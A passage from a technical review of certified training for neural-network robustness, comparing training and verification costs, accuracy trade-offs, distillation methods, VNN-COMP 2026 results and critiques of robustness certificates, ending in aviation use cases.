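These results suggest using the 100-second limit to choose a network and the 1,000-second limit to certify it. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, comparing the finalists at the shorter limit takes 208 hours. Verifying the chosen network at the longer limit adds about 132 hours, for a total of 340 hours instead of 1,311.

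A team can also choose a training method whose networks are easier to verify. On Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the IBP check alone certified 54.2% of test images for the network trained with IBP, close to the 56.0% that MN-BaB certified. For the network trained with MTL-IBP, the IBP check certified 0.6% and MN-BaB 64.4%. The higher certified accuracy of MTL-IBP thus depends almost entirely on slow verification. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks took an average of 47 seconds per image to verify, which is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for a system that checks each input as it arrives.

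Without certified training, complete verification may fail to certify any images. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the first ten test images for each adversarially trained network, and it certified none of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks had failed on 72% of the test images for the PGD network. Running a verifier to the limit on all of those would take about 2,000 hours, or 84 days, and might still certify none of them.

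Verification time is harder to predict than training time. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues report 1.4 hours, while Kaulen and colleagues report 104 hours. The lower figure is hard to explain, because 76 of the 10,000 images in Mao and colleagues' results withstood the attacks but remained uncertified. At 1,000 seconds each, those images would take 21 hours, so the verifier must have stopped early on many of them or processed several at once. The 104-hour figure is safer for planning.

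### Shortening the work

Training schedules have already become much shorter. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, an IBP epoch took 75 seconds. At that speed, the original recipe's 3,200 epochs would take 67 hours, while their 160 take 3.3 hours. Kaulen and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues' 2021 work with shortening the period over which ε rises. Nobody has measured how much of the time saved comes from that change and how much from the others.

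Shortening the rise further may gain little. Kaulen and colleagues varied its length from 10 epochs to three quarters of the schedule. SABR did better with a longer rise on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on TinyImageNet. Because they kept the total number of epochs fixed, a shorter rise saved no time. It would save time only if training also ended sooner.

Knowledge transfer can also save time on retraining, at least for randomised smoothing, where Vaishnavi and colleagues' method takes about an eighth as long as SmoothMix. The saving grows with each release. Suppose a manufacturer releases five versions of a classifier. With transfer, the first version takes about half as long as a SmoothMix run, including the time to train a small robust network to copy from, and each later version takes about an eighth as long. Training all five therefore takes about as long as one SmoothMix run, instead of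 five.

This method failed for a network trained with CROWN-IBP. A version that worked for the IBP family would shorten training, but the new weights would still need new proofs, so the total time would fall by a smaller proportion. Based on Mao and colleagues' times for MTL-IBP, training and certifying a CIFAR-10 network takes 85 hours, ten of them for training. Cutting training to an eighth would reduce the total to about 76 hours, a saving of about 10%.

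Linearity grafting avoids computing bounds at every training step. It starts from an adversarially trained network and replaces some of its ReLUs with straight lines, which are easier to verify. Suppose the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere in [−2, 2]. A complete verifier may have to split the problem in two at that ReLU. If the line y = 0.4x replaces it, the output lies in [−0.8, 0.8] and the verifier doesn't need to split there.

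In 2022, Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced grafting, which replaces some ReLUs with linear functions. They chose ReLUs that were often uncertain but had little effect on the output. Han and Kim instead look for the ones that loosen the bounds most. They run a few thousand training images through the network and record how widely each ReLU's input can range. They then score each ReLU by multiplying that range by the largest weight that connects it to the ReLUs already selected in the next layer. Working backwards from the last layers, they replace the ReLUs with high scores and others that are frequently uncertain. Finally, they train the network further against a fast attack, which also adjusts the slope and height of each line during training.

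Han and Kim timed grafting, IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, training a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on one RTX A6000. Grafting took 39 minutes, IBP 77 and MTL-IBP 183. The grafted network's certified accuracy was between those of the other two. Han and Kim do not say whether the 39 minutes include the adversarial training that produced the starting network. If they don't, grafting saves less time for a team that doesn't already have such a network.

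Grafting takes 145 minutes less to train than MTL-IBP, but the grafted network takes longer to verify. With a limit of 300 seconds, verification averaged 29 seconds per image for the grafted network, 17 for MTL-IBP and 4 for IBP. These averages exclude images that the network misclassified or that an attack had already broken. Over all test images, verification averaged about 17 seconds for grafting and 11 for MTL-IBP. At these rates, the extra verification time equals the training time saved after about 1,400 test images, so grafting would take longer overall for a full test set of 10,000.

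Grafting compares more favourably with adversarial training, since the same network averaged 134 seconds of verification per image before grafting. Han and Kim reduced the grafted network's average to 14 seconds, below that of MTL-IBP, by removing small weights and adding a penalty that pushes uncertain ReLUs towards being always on or always off. They give no training time for this version. On handwritten digits, the same combination took 14 seconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the older form of grafting. For now, grafting seems most useful to a team that already has an adversarially trained network and needs to certify only a modest number of inputs.

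### How far the methods have scaled

TinyImageNet, with 100,000 training images, is the largest image set in both the benchmark by Mao and colleagues and the one by Kaulen and colleagues. Among the VNN-COMP 2026 entries, the deepest networks trained with certified bounds are residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. One has 19 convolutional and two fully connected layers, close to the widely used ResNet-18, and classifies small photographs into 100 classes. Another has 17 convolutional layers and classifies TinyImageNet images.

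The contest included larger and more complex networks, but these had little or no certified training. The largest that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Two others are vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns which to relate to each other. Because transformers are hard to verify, the entrants reduced these to two and three layers. They trained both mainly against PGD, giving IBP a weight of only 0.01 in one and none in the other.

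Training time has so far grown fairly predictably with network and dataset size. Doubling the filters in CNN7's convolutional layers made Kaulen and colleagues' searches take about 1.7 times as long for both IBP and MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet has eight times as many training pixels as CIFAR-10, with twice as many images and four times as many pixels in each. With the same number of epochs, tuning on it took 7.9 times as long for IBP and 6.7 times as long for MTL-IBP.

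If training time continued to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, a single MTL-IBP run on full ImageNet would take about 825 hours, or 34 days, on one H100. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, contain about 157 times as many pixels as TinyImageNet's. A company could afford one such run, but a search of 300 trials would take 28 years of processor time. These extrapolated times are probably too low, since a harder task would need a larger network than CNN7.

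There is no similar rule for verification. Worst-case verification time grows exponentially with network size, but the measured effect of size varies. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of filters more than doubled the share of time-outs at 2/255 but did not change it at 8/255. Even a small network can be hard to verify if the property covers a wide range of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. When researchers first tried to verify their safety properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

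## What the extra computation buys in accuracy and guarantees

Certified training produces networks that a verifier can prove robust on most test images at a small radius, but these networks misclassify more unaltered images. Mao and colleagues measured this tradeoff fairly by training the same CNN7 architecture with every method and tuning each method systematically. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of the 10,000 test images.

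| Training | Natural, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 | – | – | 91.27 | – | – |
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
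| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

At 2/255, a team that switched from standard training to MTL-IBP would misclassify 1,245 more unaltered images and gain proofs for 6,441. A team that switched from PGD would misclassify 985 more, and 472 fewer images would withstand the attacks Mao and colleagues tried.

### How much each figure establishes

With 10,000 test images, natural accuracy estimates accuracy on similar unaltered photographs to within about 0.8 percentage points.

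At 2/255, the verifier proved the MTL-IBP network robust on 64.41% of the images, and attacks failed on 67.69%. The share of images on which the network is robust therefore lies between those values, with only 3.28% undecided. For the PGD network, that share could be anywhere between about 0 and 72.41%.

The "about 0" is based on ten test images, none of which the verifier could prove robust. Even if it could verify 26% of all images, there would be a 5% chance of it failing on all ten. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a larger check on similar adversarially trained networks, using 500 images and up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier proved 1.2% of the images robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, so "about 0" is fair for both. But it verified 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, so adversarial training alone may produce some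 certified accuracy at a very small radius.

Small differences in adversarial accuracy between adversarial and certified training mean little, because Mao and colleagues tested the two groups of networks with different attacks. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on the adversarially trained networks. On the networks from certified training, they combined PGD attacks with the verifier's own search for counterexamples. They judge this combination to be about as strong as AutoAttack in general and slightly stronger on networks from certified training. SABR's lead of 0.18 points over PGD training at 8/255 is therefore too small to rank the two methods.

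Certified accuracy is a lower limit only if the verifier is correct, and verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. They counted 94 such answers from NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637 problems and came fourth. Anyone who relies on a certified figure in a safety argument should confirm it with a second verifier.

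### Large gains at small radii and a stall at large ones

Certified training has improved a good deal since 2021, but mostly at small radii. The table compares Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP networks with Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks and the standard-width MTL-IBP networks entered in VNN-COMP 2026. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | IBP, 2021 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | MTL-IBP, 2026 |
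|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 83.54 / 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 57.19 / 35.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

Over five years, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 13.2 points at a radius of 2/255 but by only 0.5 points at 8/255, where natural accuracy rose by 8.3 points. A team that needs the larger radius therefore gives up less natural accuracy than it would have in 2021, but gets almost the same certified accuracy.

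At 2/255, MTL-IBP and SABR can leave the intervals loose and rely on a complete verifier for the proofs. At 8/255, each pixel can vary four times as much, so far more ReLUs can switch on or off inside the box, and the verifier would have many more cases to check. Training has to prevent this by keeping the intervals narrow, which constrains the weights. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for a larger radius had much tighter IBP bounds, and they warn that carelessly relaxing the constraint at these radii can lower certified accuracy.

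The constraint also leaves part of the network unused. IBP narrows intervals partly by switching ReLUs off, and a ReLU that always outputs zero contributes nothing to the network's output. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more ReLUs active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did.

Faster verification would barely help at 8/255. For every certified method that Mao and colleagues tested there, adversarial accuracy was less than 0.8 points above certified accuracy, so attacks had already broken nearly all the images that the verifier could not prove robust. Likewise, the contest network had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and 1.34% of checks timed out, so it can be robust on at most 36.83% of the images. Better verifiers could still help at 2/255, where a wider version of the contest network had a natural accuracy of 85.37% but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with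 14.33% of checks timing out. It is not yet known whether this version is more robust than the standard one.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255. If so, a team that needs a large radius would gain more from changing the architecture than from training a ReLU network for longer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a natural accuracy of 54.84% at this radius for SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, so the images themselves do not seem to set the limit. SortNet is designed so that changing each input value by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, which means that no permitted change can overturn a top score that leads by more than 2ε. At smaller radii, SortNet does much worse than ReLU networks, with a certified accuracy of 56.94% on CIFAR-10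 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

### Comparing trade-offs instead of single networks

Every certified training method can produce many networks with different trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. Most papers report only one network for each method, so a comparison between methods depends on which trade-off each team chose.

Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is at least as good in both natural and certified accuracy and better in one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, their search found one SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, and another with 80.15% and 64.44%. Both can be on the front because each is better on one measure. The SABR network that Mao and colleagues reported, with 77.86% and 63.61%, is worse than either on both measures.

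The search program chose each new combination of settings by how far it predicted the result would extend the front. Kaulen and colleagues also set minimum accuracies, which at 2/255 were 60% natural and 40% certified. Without these minimums, the program could have tuned SABR or MTL-IBP into plain adversarial training, with high natural accuracy and almost no proofs of robustness.

The results show that earlier researchers had tuned the older methods poorly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, though part of this gain may come from running it without loss fusion. On TinyImageNet, SABR's natural accuracy rose from 30.58% to 40.61% and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86%. MTL-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%,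 which is higher than either TinyImageNet network in VNN-COMP 2026 achieved.

The weight on the ordinary loss was a neglected setting. Gowal and colleagues shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss during training, but later researchers dropped this step. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP gave better trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy when training spent longer on the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues had found that zero weight on the ordinary loss worked best for IBP, probably because they tuned for certified accuracy alone, while Kaulen and colleagues looked for good combinations of the two.

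No method was best in every setting. On TinyImageNet, and to a lesser extent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR was better for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and the differences were small. One IBP network had 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy, and a comparable MTL-IBP network had 54.18% and 35.27%. A team that cares only about the guarantee at this radius could therefore use plain IBP, which trains in about half the time. MTL-IBP's longer training would add about three percentage points of natural accuracy.

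All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. The chosen settings therefore score well partly by luck on those particular images. If 100 settings were equally good, and chance alone gave their test scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring one would on average look about 1.25 points better than it is.

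Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on test images by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with settings chosen on a separate validation set. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 almost all were. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well certified training works on new data. The validation set took up 20% of the training images, so training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

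Results also depend on the random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues trained their chosen settings with three seeds each, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some networks no longer belonged on the front. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant, and many claimed advances in this field are smaller than that.

### Teaching certified networks with adversarially trained ones

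Two papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation. As in Vaishnavi and colleagues' knowledge transfer, a student network copies a teacher, here an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

De Palma starts from CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the scores under attack with their IBP bounds and then computes a single loss. He adds a penalty for differences between the two networks in the layer just before the scores. Suppose the teacher's value at one point in that layer is 1.0 for the unaltered image. The student's value is 0.9 under attack, and IBP puts it in [0.2, 2.0]. With a weight of 0.1 on the bounds, the mixed range is

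lower end: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

upper end: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.01.

The lower end of the interval is further from the teacher's value, so the penalty is (1.0 − 0.83)² = 0.0289. The penalty shrinks as the student's value under attack approaches the teacher's and as the interval narrows.

De Palma trained each version six times, and these are the average results in per cent. ImageNet64 contains the ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

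| Benchmark | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, with teacher | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

The gains were larger than the variation between runs, except for certified accuracy at 8/255. The gains closed only part of the gap to the teacher, whose natural accuracy was 88.23% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 40.30% on ImageNet64.

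Melis and colleagues use the teacher more simply in their method, AD-CERT, which keeps the structure of MTL-IBP but changes the attack part of the loss. This part now pushes the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image, rather than towards the correct label. These probabilities set a finite target, whereas training on labels always rewards a larger lead for the correct class. If the teacher gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the ideal difference between the student's two scores is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1.

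On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%. Its certified accuracy was on average 0.37 points above that of the best earlier ReLU networks in Melis and colleagues' comparison, a difference smaller than the seed variation Kaulen and colleagues measured.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats De Palma's method by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 when both run in the same software. De Palma's method reached only 59.80% in that test, compared with 64.60% in his own paper, which is about half a point below AD-CERT's result. Melis and colleagues trained De Palma's method with the settings they chose for AD-CERT and with a different teacher, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

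Each AD-CERT training step needs little extra computation, since the teacher runs forward only once on each batch. Most of the extra computation goes into training the teacher. Based on Mao and colleagues' training times for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a team without a suitable teacher would need nearly 80% more training time. A team that already uses adversarial training has a teacher and needs almost no extra time.

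Careful tuning has so far achieved at least as much as distillation. The MTL-IBP network from VNN-COMP 2026 was trained without a teacher and reached 83.54% natural and 66.04% certified accuracy, beating both distilled networks on both measures. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether its settings were chosen on the test images. If they were, that could account for some of the lead. Nobody has yet reported a distilled network tuned as thoroughly, so the gains from tuning and distillation may add up.

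### Adversarial training as the cheaper alternative

For a team that doesn't need proofs, adversarial training looks like the better choice. At 2/255, PGD training beat MTL-IBP by 9.9 points in natural accuracy and 4.7 points in adversarial accuracy. It also took about a fifth less training time and needs no verification. At 8/255, EDAC beat MTL-IBP by 24.7 points in natural accuracy and 6.5 points in adversarial accuracy, but its long training time means it doesn't save computation.

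De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. They compared certified and adversarial training on several image tasks, measuring the size of an attack both by the largest change to any pixel and by Euclidean distance. In most tasks, certified training led to more errors on both unaltered and attacked images. In Mao and colleagues' results, the newer methods narrow this gap at small radii but don't close it.

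Adversarial accuracy covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Mao and colleagues note that defences without proofs have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. At a radius of 2/255, a new attack would have to break 11% of the images on which the PGD network now withstands attack to lower its adversarial accuracy to MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. At 8/255, the corresponding figure is 17% for EDAC but only 1.4% for PGD, because the PGD network is robust on at most 35.93% of the images and MTL-IBP is proven robust on 35.41%.

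PGD training has a better record than many other defences. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, who found that PGD-trained networks remained effective against strong attacks. This record makes a sudden loss of 11% less likely, though it can't rule one out. A team facing attackers with money and time should give the proof more weight than a team that expects only known attacks.

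Certified training also makes it practical to check at run time whether an attacker could exploit a given input, which a PGD network's output does not show. Plain IBP has lower certified accuracy than MTL-IBP but may be better for these checks, because MTL-IBP depends on slow verification.

Certified training sometimes improves resistance to attacks. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, TAPS had an adversarial accuracy of 94.66%, higher than PGD's 93.83% but lower than EDAC's 95.02%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. They focused on adversarial training with a single attack step, which is fast but can fail suddenly, leaving the network robust to the one-step attack but not to longer ones. A certified training method tuned for the purpose prevented this failure, and in some settings it matched training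 with many attack steps. A simpler penalty on the bounds had similar effects and took less time. The researchers aimed to improve tested robustness, so the result supports using bounds to aid adversarial training even when nobody plans to verify the network.

Distillation can also help adversarial training. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP part of AD-CERT, the student reached an adversarial accuracy of 73.62% at 2/255, compared with 72.41% for its teacher, and its natural accuracy stayed within 0.03 points of the teacher's. The student had to be trained on attacked images, because one trained to match the same teacher only on unaltered images had an adversarial accuracy of 30.72%.

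### What image benchmarks leave out

Certified training reduces natural accuracy by amounts that vary too much between benchmarks to predict the loss on a new task. Compared with standard training of the same network, MTL-IBP reduced natural accuracy by 0.3 points on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, 12 points on both TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 at their smaller radii, and 37 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The loss on medical scans or radar images could fall anywhere in this range, so a manufacturer has to train both kinds of network on its own data to measure it.

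An average over a test set can also hide groups of inputs with much weaker protection. De Palma's distilled networks had an average certified accuracy of 14.12% on ImageNet64, but one of them reached only 5.6% on the first 500 test images, probably because those images come from only a few of the 1,000 classes. In a safety-critical system, the weakly protected group might be children on a road or a rare kind of tumour, so a safety argument needs a certified accuracy for each important group.

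Using several certified networks together may not solve this problem, because they tend to fail on the same inputs. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on 10,000 handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3 and found 452 images on which none of the six networks could be certified. They would have expected none if the networks had failed independently.

Benchmarks count every error equally, although mistaking a cat for a dog matters less than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit. They also reduce each task to choosing one label for a whole image, whereas a car has to detect and locate every object in view. VNN-COMP 2026 included a simplified object detector, and a proof succeeded if at least one bounding box still identified the right object with enough confidence under every permitted change. Such a proof does not rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there.

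Even a benchmark from the right field may make a network look better than it is. One traffic-sign network in the same contest correctly classified 96.45% of German test signs but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, on the classes that both datasets share. This 15-point drop occurred without an attacker and is larger than the accuracy lost by choosing MTL-IBP over standard training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

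## Whether the guarantee matches real hazards

The proofs described so far cover small, independent changes to each input value. An attacker who controls a digital image can make these changes, but a camera on a car is far more likely to encounter fog, glare, dirt or an unfamiliar traffic sign. Certified training is therefore worth the slower training mainly where the proof covers the input changes that a system's real hazards cause.

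### The argument that certificates do not yet give security

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that today's certificates may appear to protect users while providing little actual security. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

They note that altered and misclassified images can also receive certificates. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with the same confidence, so every input would receive a worthless certificate.

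A constant classifier would score only 10% certified accuracy on ten equally common classes, because the measure counts only correct answers. Altered images are a harder problem because a live image has no label, but the objection applies mainly to attackers who exceed the certified radius. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, and the system checks every image it receives at radius ε. If the check succeeds, the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box around the received image. That box includes the original image, which differs from the received one by at most ε per pixel, so the attack did not change the network's answer. A successful attack can pass the check only if the attacker exceeded ε or the system accepts certificates smaller than ε.

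An attacker can make this defence reject images that the model classifies correctly. If an image has a certificate at exactly ε, an attacker can move it to the edge of its certified box, where another class may begin just outside. The model's answer is still right there, but the check fails and the system gives no answer. To rule this out, the original image needs a certificate at 2ε. A team that fears changes of 2/255 would then have to train and verify at 4/255, and certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. The extra refusals may be tolerable in a system that can hand difficult images to a person, but not in a car approaching a pedestrian.

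Cullen and colleagues also claim that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance can skip that region and search further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a system that visibly declines some inputs reveals which checks failed, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute the certificates. But the information is of little use to an attacker who cannot go beyond the certified radius.

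Their premise about the shape of the guaranteed region is the most damaging for present methods. A certificate for one measure of distance says little about another. If a certificate has radius r under a norm of order p, the radius it guarantees under a norm of order q is only

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

where d is the number of input values. The order is 2 for straight-line distance and ∞ for the largest change to any value. A smoothed classifier's straight-line radius of 0.58 is enough to cover the box for ε = 2/255 on a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the same radius guarantees a change to every value at once of only 0.58/√150,528, or less than 0.4 of the 255 pixel steps.

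An IBP certificate at 2/255 covers changes of up to two steps out of 255 in each pixel value, which guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.0078. Changing one pixel value by three steps puts the image outside the certified region. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than that, and turning the sign slightly changes many pixels along its edges.

A team can answer this objection by certifying against the kinds of input changes that match its own threat. Cullen and colleagues mention work on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions in a sequence. The choice is narrower for image networks. The methods that Mao and colleagues compare limit only the largest change to any input value, and their benchmark excludes patch attacks.

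Another complaint is that practitioners can't tell which certification method suits them. According to Cullen and colleagues, research papers rarely compare the resources that different methods need, and they test on a few image sets that may not resemble the intended use. The timings from Mao and colleagues and from Kaulen and colleagues provide some of the missing resource comparisons, but only for image benchmarks.

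Cullen and colleagues say that a guarantee is useless if the deployed code is unsound, and point to attacks on privacy software that exploited rounding errors. Rounding also affects neural networks. Ladner and colleagues found that different programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers therefore did not penalise a claimed counterexample that fell short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, but they did not accept it as a refutation either. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the running system on inputs very close to the boundary between two answers.

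Finally, Cullen and colleagues predict that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They argue that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of a partial improvement. The user studies they cite are about privacy guarantees rather than robustness certificates. If they are right, manufacturers should state the radius, the norm and the certified share wherever they mention a certificate, but this would not be a reason to train a network differently.

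### Blur, noise and changes in brightness

In most safety-critical systems, corrupted images are more common than attacks. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on two collections of corrupted images, MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered by 15 kinds of corruption, none of which appeared in training. The researchers divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on unaltered ones.

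On both collections, certified training helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but it made networks less robust to changes in brightness or contrast than standard training did. Adversarial training showed the same general pattern, though the two methods differed on some corruptions. For example, certified training did well on digits reduced to outlines, while adversarial training did better on digits with a stripe across them.

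Mao and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that training enforces robustness only in the immediate neighbourhood of each image. A change in brightness alters every pixel at once. Adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values of a small photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a straight-line distance of 5.5, compared with 0.55 when 0.1 is added to only 30 values. The furthest corner of the box for ε = 8/255 is 1.74 away, so the brightened image lies well outside the neighbourhood that training covered.

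This explains why local damage is easier, but the guarantee still doesn't cover local damage. Changing even one value by 0.1 leaves the box for ε = 8/255, which allows a change of only 0.031. Blur can change pixels at a sharp edge by much more, so the better results under blur come from testing and aren't guaranteed. A uniform change in brightness smaller than ε stays inside the box, so the proof covers it.

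The ratio that Mao and colleagues report also makes certified training look better than plain accuracy would. This hardly matters on handwritten digits, where all the networks classify at least 98% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network classifies 54.28% of unaltered photographs correctly and the standard network 91.27%. If the standard network kept only 60% of its accuracy under blur, it would still classify 54.8% correctly, more than the MTL-IBP network does without blur. A manufacturer should compare the networks' accuracy on corrupted images instead of this ratio.

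Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on corrupted images either, and the training radius rarely made much difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that more varied training images might help with changes that affect the whole image, though this might lower certified accuracy. They also suspect that certified training constrains networks more than untargeted corruptions require. Certified training could make a system less safe if its camera has to work at dusk and no attack is expected.

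### Guarantees at points and over regions

Robustness around test images is a pointwise guarantee. A region-wide guarantee covers every input within stated ranges, including those nobody has collected. It supports a safety argument better because an engineer can state the requirement as ranges of speeds and distances, and the proof holds for every value in those ranges.

Combining pointwise proofs to cover a whole region is practical only when the network has very few inputs. At ε = 2/255, each proof covers a box spanning about 1/64 of each input's range. Covering the whole input space would take 64⁵ boxes, or about a billion, for a network with five inputs, and 64³⁰⁷² for one that takes 32×32 colour photographs. Verifiers that work over regions avoid most of this work by proving large, easy parts at once and splitting only the difficult ones.

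A region-wide proof also needs a requirement that can be written as a formula. Nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so researchers instead prove that image classifiers are robust around examples.

The table lists six systems from VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues give no training time for any of them and do not compare their accuracy with that of systems given standard training. These cases therefore show what researchers can prove, but not how much extra training time or lost accuracy this involves in each sector.

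| System | Network | Inputs that the proofs cover | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 networks, 300 ReLUs each | Ranges of aircraft states | Standard |
| Bearing life estimation | 3 convolutional networks | Neighbourhoods of test points, and some ranges | Not stated |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 4 and 6 convolutional layers | Tiny camera movements from test positions | Not stated |
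| Medical query filter (safeNLP) | One hidden layer of 128 ReLUs | Boxes around test sentences | Adversarial |
| Neural safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 weights | A whole bounded state space | Adversarial, then on counterexamples from a verifier |
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 weights | States within a stability region | Certified |

### Aviation

Each ACAS Xu network takes inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers wrote ten properties as rules over ranges of these inputs. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

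The contest checks four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 checks. At 116 seconds each, they take at most six hours. Developers trained the networks in the ordinary way, as a compact substitute for a large table of scores. Many of the checks finished even with early verifiers, which were much slower. Certified training may therefore be unnecessary for a network this small, and the team can spend its computing time on verification instead. A rule that covers whole ranges of distance and speed is much closer to an aviation safety requirement than a box around a test image is.

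These networks are research subjects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three cases in MLEAP, a research project on evaluating machine learning for aviation.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace worked on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. They used formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques for software and hardware, to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Their 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that these methods can support several of EASA's certification objectives for machine learning, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

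The estimates from this network go to maintenance staff on the ground, so a wrong one does not immediately endanger a flight. The partners assessed the network with formal methods, which is different from training it with bounds. Collins also had a commercial interest in the result, since a presentation by Collins Aerospace (2023) lists positioning the company as a technology leader among the project's goals.

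Collins contributed three networks for the same kind of task to the contest, with between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs from a series of sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- Robustness, in which between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% and the estimate must stay close to its original value.
- Monotonicity, in which a shift of 5% to 20% in the readings must move the estimate in the expected direction.
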